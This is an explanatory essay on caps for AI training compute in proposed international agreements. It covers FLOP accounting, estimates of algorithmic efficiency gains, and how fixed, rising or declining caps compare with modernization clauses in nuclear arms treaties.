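# Fixed, rising and declining caps on AI training, and how arms treaties allowed for modernization

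## What a training cap limits and why its level is disputed

A training cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several proposed international agreements include one to stop or slow the arrival of AI systems that people could not control. Computation is convenient to limit because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count, and because models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation. But researchers keep finding methods that get the same result with less computation, so a cap that prevents dangerous models one year may fail to do so a few years later. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the cap should stay fixed, rise on a schedule, fall to offset better methods, or change in response to an agreed measurement or safety milestone. American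 and Soviet negotiators faced a similar decision about missiles, which engineers kept improving while treaties limited how many each side could have.

### Counting the computation in a training run

Today's AI models consist mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve its outputs. Developers of language models usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then adds skills such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem. The computation used in training is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24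 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

A count of FLOP is a total, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take roughly 5,300 of these chips one week, or 530 of them ten weeks.

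There are two standard methods for counting the operations in a real training run, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reach. In the Commission's example, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s (989 trillion operations a second) at half of peak used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models the total is close to 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission asks for an estimate within 30% of the true figure, which is precise enough for disputes over where to set the limit, because those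 concern factors of ten, a hundred or a thousand.

It is harder to decide which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation. That reason is now weaker. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that the computation used for reasoning training, a form of post-training, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and might soon make up most of the total. Reasoning training also improves performance more per FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 needed only a little more computation than GPT-4o, yet it scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence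 Research Institute, counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including post-training.

The Commission does not require developers to count exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. This exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to measure one model, but a cap with the same rule would put no limit on research that lets developers get more from each later FLOP.

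### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws already contain FLOP numbers, but these are reporting thresholds, not caps. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York each use 10^26 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A developer that crosses the EU's threshold may still train the model, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

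Heim and Koessler defend reporting thresholds only as a first filter. More training computation is correlated with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each correlation is imperfect. A regulator can therefore use a FLOP count to identify models that deserve a closer look, but Heim and Koessler think the count alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

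A training cap forbids every run above a set amount of compute, so no model is produced that could be assessed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires prior approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of models that predate the agreement. They say they would rather limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This only partly answers the complaint that FLOP are a crude proxy, because it explains why a ban needs a proxy but not why FLOP are a good one. Setting the level wrongly also does more harm with a cap than with a reporting threshold. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap that is too low stops those models from being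 built. A cap that is too high allows the models the agreement is meant to prevent.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a FLOP level above which training would be illegal. The levels are 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest, acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose a level slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, wanting some margin for better algorithms.

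The thresholds in existing laws are also disputed. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the 10^25 line as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon cross, and reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update. In the United States, Anthropic has since June recommended moving to 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, so a 10^26 threshold can miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would raise costs for small firms, according to EconoTimes'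 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish and Sacks can both be right about their facts, because when developers differ widely in efficiency, a single FLOP threshold will miss the most efficient of them and catch others whose models are unremarkable.

Gains in training efficiency are a bigger problem for a cap than for a reporting threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded that agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters may have less time than their drafters assumed. A commenter replied that the claim covered only "most" models, and that Anthropic's largest may well have used more compute. This is a good reason for caution about how far compute use at the frontier has fallen, but it doesn't change the underlying point about efficiency.

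### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an improvement as either the same capability for less computation or more capability for the same computation. Both effects weaken a cap. A developer that trains up to the limit gets a better model every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the computation needed for a dangerous model may eventually fall so low that small, unmonitored clusters can supply it.

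Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, and a model would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. It would take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, training the model would be illegal now but legal in two years, even though the treaty hadn't changed.

Effective compute expresses the same change as a single quantity. It is the training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. In the example, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24, because it achieves what 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have achieved with today's methods. As a formula:

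**E(t) = C(t) × g^t**

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, C(t) is the nominal cap (the number of FLOP written in the agreement), g is the yearly efficiency gain, and E(t) is the effective compute that the cap permits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same construction, with an "algorithmic multiplier" in place of g^t. Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, and these examples use 3 only to keep the arithmetic simple.

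The formula is a simplification, partly because g probably varies with the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 times at 10^25. If real techniques behave like this, a value of g measured on the biggest runs will overstate how fast models improve under a low cap.

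Effective compute (E) is also hard to measure. Heim and Koessler point out that it depends on the performance test chosen, can't be known until after training, and may require access to a company's secrets to check. They advise regulators against using it. A drafter can still use E to choose the level of a cap, but the text will state the cap in terms of C.

### Three policies, and two meanings of "fixed"

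C₀ is the cap on the day the agreement starts. Under a constant cap, the nominal number stays at C₀. Under a rising cap, the parties multiply it each year by some r greater than 1, and under a declining cap, they divide it each year by g. The table uses C₀ = 10^24 FLOP, g = 3 and r = 2.

| Policy | Nominal cap, C(t) | Effective compute, E(t) | Nominal cap after 3 years | Effective compute after 3 years |
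|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | C₀ | C₀ × g^t | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Rising | C₀ × r^t | C₀ × (r × g)^t | 8 × 10^24 | 2.16 × 10^26 |
| Declining | C₀ ÷ g^t | C₀ | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 |

A cap that moves on evidence has no such formula, because C then depends on what the evidence turns out to be.

A "fixed" cap could mean either of two rows in the table. If the number in the treaty never changes, the permitted effective compute rises 27-fold in three years, at a pace that depends on researchers rather than on the parties to the agreement. If the permitted effective compute never changes, the number has to fall to a twenty-seventh of its original value over the same period. Two governments could therefore both agree to a "fixed limit" and find a few years later that they had meant different things.

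Effective compute can grow even under a declining cap. If the parties halve the cap every year while methods become three times as efficient, the effective compute it allows still grows by 50% a year. The two meanings of "fixed" coincide only when algorithms stop improving (g = 1). This may be one reason Scher and colleagues pair their cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

### Limiting how many and limiting how good

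The reference article *Arms Control and Disarmament* divides limits on weapons into quantitative ones, which restrict the number of specific weapons, and qualitative ones, which regulate their design. The START treaty of 1991, which held the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers, was mainly quantitative. SALT II, signed in 1979, also had numerical ceilings but added a qualitative rule that allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. A qualitative limit can also be a number, because the distinction depends on what the treaty limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which restrained the power of new warhead designs but not the number of warheads.

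A training cap resembles the test ban in that it applies to each run separately and doesn't limit the number of runs. But it is a quantitative limit, since it restricts the amount of computation and not the quality of the methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes a qualitative rule, which requires every run above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques from an approved list.

Modernization clauses in arms treaties state which improvements a country may make to the weapons it is allowed to keep, because better missiles can undo much of what a limit on their number achieves. Better algorithms can also weaken a limit on training FLOP in this way, so the drafters of a training cap have to decide which improvements to permit and whether to adjust the cap to compensate.

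## How fast better algorithms loosen a fixed number

A fixed cap loosens as fast as researchers improve their training methods, a rate given by the yearly gain g. Published estimates of g run from about 2 to about 60. Over three years, a cap would loosen ninefold at the low end and about 200,000-fold at the high end. A drafter therefore needs to know where the estimates come from and which apply to developers working under a cap.

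### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation developers needed to reach the same level of performance in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model that classified photographs, with one forty-fourth of the FLOP. The computation needed fell by an average factor of about 1.7 a year.

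Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of past models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that study found that methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, or roughly 22,000 times over about a decade. Policy papers usually round the yearly figure to 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs it with a 1.3-fold yearly increase in the computation that a dollar buys. If both figures are right, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by almost three quarters every year. Cheaper chips don't change what a FLOP cap permits, but they make it easier to break the cap in secret.

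A more recent estimate, about twice as high, comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models master most benchmarks within a year or two, so no single test can track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. Then they related capability to training FLOP, F:

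**capability = k × ln(F) + b**

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models of different sizes were compared within each generation because they shared one recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore added as much capability each year as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

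The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much progress would continue under a fixed cap. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and the researchers calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. GPT-5 scored about one unit above the original GPT-4. A gain of that size takes about two years at the overall rate, and would take about three and a half with no growth in training computation.

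The figure of 6 is uncertain. Each LLaMA generation supplied only four models, and the three generations imply gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The researchers distrust the 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also got a central estimate of 9 when they followed the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models. The 9 may be more relevant to a cap, because a developer working at the limit would want to use the most efficient methods.

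*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year from several studies.

### Why the estimates differ so much

One reason is the choice of target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that Hernandez and Brown's result could change by a factor of about ten depending on whether the target is easy or difficult. Older methods could reach an easy target with a little more computation, so the newer methods seem to contribute less.

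Studies also differ in what they count as a training method. Some cover only pre-training, while those that use benchmark scores also capture the effects of post-training, including reasoning training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, so a study that includes it will report a higher g. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, for example when developers prepare their models for particular tests.

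The hardest problem is separating the effects of more computation and better methods on model quality, because developers pursued both over the same years. In the LLaMA figures, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimated gain from 4 times a year to 20, because the lower value attributes less of the improvement to computation and more to methods. Whitfill, a critic of the 2024 study, has argued that correcting for this kind of bias might cut the study's 22,000-fold total by a factor of ten.

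### The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss

All these estimates describe past years, and there are signs that progress sped up in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models as part of a proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*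 (2026), a Swedish news report.

Neither slope is an estimate of g, because loss falls both when developers find better methods and when they use more computation, and the curve doesn't separate the two. A real acceleration in research would produce a break like this one, but so would a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity almost at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the data, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line, and it is about twice the earlier slope, not seven times.

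Anthropic's figures suggest that a backlog at OpenAI is not the whole explanation. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

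Some of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. The test set was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss can fall faster without capability growing faster by the same factor. Two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in trend in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can climb while loss barely moves. This fits Kaplan's point that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The 2026 data therefore don't provide a new value of g, but they make it risky to assume that the 2012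 to 2023 rate still holds.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most estimates also treat g as the same for training runs of every size, although it is probably lower for small ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models with modern components, then removed components to measure how much more computation a model needed without them. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the components together, including the move from the LSTM (an older network design) to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7. Even after adding published figures for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the researchers could explain only a 76-fold gain at very small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

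They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage kept growing, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023, the advantage becomes 352-fold, and the total gain from all the methods they considered is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and they warn that the result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves with size.

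On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from developers using more computation every year on a few methods that benefit from it. A cap would stop that increase, and g would probably fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Raising A helps only until A reaches T, so with T held at the cap, capability could never exceed T², however good the algorithms became.

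A drafter should be careful about relying on this for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That cap is well below the largest recent runs, but it is nearly 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold gain. Developers would already have had those gains when the agreement began. The smaller g applies only to later methods that need more than 10^24 FLOP to show their advantage, and the MIT study stops at methods from 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the possibility that efficiency improves faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but it doesn't have enough data to test this.

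*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the bias towards large scale may also have arisen because researchers expected more computation each year and so developed methods suited to large runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and g could recover.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the design always gives the same twofold advantage over them. A high g relative to abandoned methods is therefore weak evidence about how fast researchers will improve on today's methods.

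### What a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit

The table applies five of these values to a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP, the level in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The entries are effective compute, measured from the day the agreement began. The value 2.1 is the MIT estimate, 3 is the 2024 study's figure as commonly rounded, 6 and 9 are the benchmark study's two central figures, and 60 is the top of the range in *The Closing Window*.

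| Yearly gain g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the cap permits the equivalent of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

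Errors in g compound, so the rows for 3 and 6 differ by a factor of two after one year and eight after three. Scher and colleagues set their cap at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. If a developer under the cap started with DeepSeek's methods, it could match that model after a year at g = 3, or after a little over seven months at g = 6.

The last row is hard to believe beyond the first year or so. After three years of 60-fold annual gains, a training run that first took 10^24 FLOP would need about 5 × 10^18, which a single A100 chip at full speed performs in about four hours.

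### Whether a cap would slow the research itself

The table assumes that researchers would improve their methods just as quickly under a cap. But their experiments need computation, so a cap might lower g as well as limiting the models. Barnett (2025), who also wrote *The Closing Window*, tried to measure this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He cataloged 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the FLOP used by the experiments in each improvement's original paper. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount, in many cases because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run, though testing them can still take a lot of chips.

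He then asked which of the improvements researchers could still have developed under various limits. A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A training cap would do even less than the limits he tested. His FLOP limit covers all the computation a researcher or company does in a given period, whereas a training cap applies to each run and doesn't limit the number of runs. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a developer could repeat them 25,000 times with the computation of a single run at 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer,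 so the most important improvement took little computation to discover.

Experiments are using more computation. Among improvements that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks limits at that level might then slow progress. His figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may show their worth only at large scale, so a cap could keep researchers from noticing them. The transformer is not a good example of this, because they estimate that it already had a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017, when its inventors published it.

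Other gaps in the catalog suggest that research would slow less than Barnett's figures imply. The catalog doesn't cover post-training, where experiments may need less computation, and it reflects how researchers worked when they had plenty of chips. With fewer chips, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Overall, a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would probably have little effect on g in its first years. It would mainly slow work on methods for very large models, which the cap forbids anyway.

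AI systems could also take over part of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes algorithmic progress as largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. A training cap would not stop developers from using existing models for this work.

### Capability from outside the counted run

Even an accurate g would miss some gains, because developers can improve a model with computation that isn't counted in its training total. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. The benchmark study excluded distilled models from its estimate of g for this reason. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning existing models and splitting a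 run across reporting boundaries as ways around compute thresholds. He points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking for any of them.

Under a training cap, the gains from distillation would probably run out. The best teacher models would be those trained before the agreement, and nobody could legally train better ones with more FLOP. Developers could use distillation to bring small, cheap models closer to their level, but distillation alone is unlikely to take them much further.

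Inference, the computation used to run a finished model, has no such natural limit. A developer can let the model reason for longer or make more attempts at a problem, and none of this counts as training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around when reasoning models arrived. Developers increased inference, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't be used to separate the effects of these changes. An index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. The benchmark-based values of g already include part of the effect of inference, so adding a separate allowance for inference to a g of 6 would count that part twice.

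To limit inference, inspectors would have to watch many more chips. *The Closing Window* estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model that became dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference would need a large cluster, which inspectors would probably be monitoring already. If a modest amount were enough, they would have to monitor small clusters too.

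## Holding the cap fixed

A drafter could accept this loosening and keep the cap fixed, but most of the four proposals that name a cap make some provision for changing it. The table shows the cap levels listed in *How to Catch a GPU*, along with any provisions for changing them.

### What the proposals allow

| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | License or monitoring from | Can the number change? |
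|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Yes, and they expect to lower it |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No level given | Yes, on the advice of an expert panel |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Miotti's earlier draft treaty has yearly reviews |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | The figure is an example, and the United States could lift its pause |

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject a permanent number. They think better methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and they want regulators to be able to revise it quickly. One trigger for revision would be a model that matches earlier performance with less computation, which implies a lower cap. Their figure of 10^25 is also less strict than the table suggests. It is their example of a ceiling that brings closer scrutiny when a developer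 crosses it, which is nearer to a reporting threshold than to a ban. Koopmanschap also co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, which gives some support to the stricter reading, but 10^25 is best treated as an illustration.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty in 2023 that starts with a cap of 10^24. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap, and the draft states that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. An international agency would later take over the adjustments. It could also lift the cap altogether, given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so the cap could move in either direction. *A Narrow Path*, the 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, sets its cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27, and also limits processing speed to 10^19 operations a second. If that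 limit applies to each cluster of chips, a cluster would have to run for more than three years to reach 10^27, so the speed limit would usually stop a developer before the training cap did.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) combines a hard cap on training with a limit on how fast anyone may run a model. The 10^27 figure comes from a worked example in an appendix, which begins with an American pause on larger runs. The United States would urge other countries to take similar steps and could lift the pause if they refused.

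Even when a treaty or law allows a cap to be revised, the cap can end up fixed because nobody revises it. The European Commission can update the EU's 10^25 reporting threshold without Parliament's full approval, yet critics were still calling the number outdated in 2026. A drafter should therefore ask how a cap would perform if it never changed.

### The case for one permanent number

The argument for setting the cap once is that governments can agree on a round number more easily than on a formula, anyone can tell whether a developer has exceeded it, and every renegotiation gives some party a chance to walk out.

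An obvious objection to a round number is that it's arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP. LawAI, a legal research institute, answered this objection in comments on a draft California report about frontier models, arguing that most things governments regulate vary continuously and governments draw lines through them anyway. This is a good defense of having a line, but it doesn't help anyone choose where to put it. 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 are equally round, and a government whose companies have just trained a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP has a strong reason to prefer 10^27. Round numbers probably help a little by limiting the negotiation to a few powers of ten, but the parties would still have to settle differences of a factor of ten or more.

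The claim that compliance is easy to judge has better support. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a developer can estimate training computation before a run and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who evades a threshold by using less computation will generally get a less capable model, so such evasion is partly self-defeating.

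But the count depends on the definitions of a FLOP and of training compute. Miotti's 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. A developer could argue that these operations count for less, or not at all. *Keep the Future Human* defines training compute more broadly. It includes the computation used to prepare the data and, if another AI model produced the data, the computation behind that model too, going back until a human made a significant change. This would close the distillation loophole, but inspectors would have to trace the history of every dataset.

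The parties could agree on such definitions in advance, and hardware might eventually do the tracing. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposed secure processor that would attach to each intermediate result a "receipt" for the computation that produced it. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation used to make the finished model. Such processors still need years of research.

Inspectors also have to find runs that nobody declares, and how hard that is depends heavily on the level of the cap. A secret developer running H100 chips at half their peak speed would need 100 of them to reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months, 1,000 to reach 10^25, and 100,000 to reach 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 chips if nobody took steps to hide them, mainly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. A hundred chips fit in a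 12-meter shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. A cap of 10^27 is therefore much easier to enforce than one of 10^24, although it permits far more dangerous models.

None of this favors a constant cap over one that changes on known dates. An inspector can check a training run against 10^25 this year and half of that next year. A constant cap would have an advantage if chips someday enforce the cap themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an oversight body approve every update to the software on such chips, because a bad update could weaken enforcement, and a constant cap would need fewer updates.

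Renegotiation remains a danger, because a government that wants to escape the agreement could use a scheduled review to demand concessions or stall. But a government that can't change a cap it finds intolerable may leave, and Miotti's 2023 draft allows withdrawal on six months' notice if a country decides that its supreme interests are at stake. A permanent cap can also fail without anyone leaving or breaking a rule, once better methods make it possible to train the kind of model it was meant to prevent while staying within the cap.

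One reply is to set the number low enough at the start. In *On the Gladstone Report*, a discussion on LessWrong, one argument runs that governments are very unlikely ever to reduce a threshold, so they should set it substantially lower than current algorithms would suggest, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. The arithmetic shows how expensive this is. To keep a model that needs D FLOP today out of reach for T years, the cap has to start at or below

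**D ÷ g^T**

If the model needs 10^26 FLOP and the cap has to last five years, the cap must be set at about 4 × 10^23 with g = 3, or 1.3 × 10^22 with g = 6. The second figure is close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would merely begin monitoring. The parties would have to ban models that used hundreds or thousands of times less compute than the one they feared, years before those models became dangerous. They would also have to rely on an estimate of g, which nobody knows well.

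The premise about renegotiation is the strongest of the three, but it supports any rule that takes effect without a new vote, including a schedule written into the original treaty. A fixed cap mainly adds simplicity, which has some value in a negotiation but probably not enough to make up for the drift.

### More capability, and more developers who can reach it

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under a fixed cap, and cheaper chips and larger budgets let more of them train at the limit. The cap therefore provides less protection over time and becomes harder to enforce, because inspectors have to watch more organizations.

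Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's supply of AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents, and estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for other work, but its owners could turn some of it to training.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the training compute thresholds that governments have chosen. They projected how much computation developers would spend on training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. They expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. They expect between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP, the level in an American export rule that the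 Trump administration has since withdrawn. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

These forecasts assume that nobody stops the developers. They estimate how many models a regulator would have to handle under a reporting threshold, or roughly how many a cap would have had to prevent. They also suggest that any given cap gets harder to adopt over time. A cap of 10^25 FLOP agreed in 2028 would affect many more companies than the same cap agreed in 2025, and many models above the limit would already exist.

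The ranges are wide, and the forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Few developers publish their training computation, so forecasters rely on outside estimates for many leading models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that public estimates for Claude models were typically too high. If other companies' models also used less computation than outsiders thought, fewer models will cross 10^26 by 2028 than forecast. That would do little to reassure a regulator, because the models would be just as capable.

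### A line that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run to date. They forecast that the number of models it covers will stay almost level, with medians of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

This approach is attractive for reporting because a regulator with a fixed staff has a steady workload. Developers remain free to train larger models, and the threshold rises as they do. However, a model that needed scrutiny in 2025 could escape it in 2028 because other models had grown larger, even though it was no less dangerous.

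The same rule is circular when used as a cap, because the cap depends on the largest run, which the cap itself limits. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP and the agreement forbids anything above a tenth of the record. The cap is then 10^26 FLOP. Nobody can legally set a new record, so the cap never changes, and the rule has the same effect as a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP.

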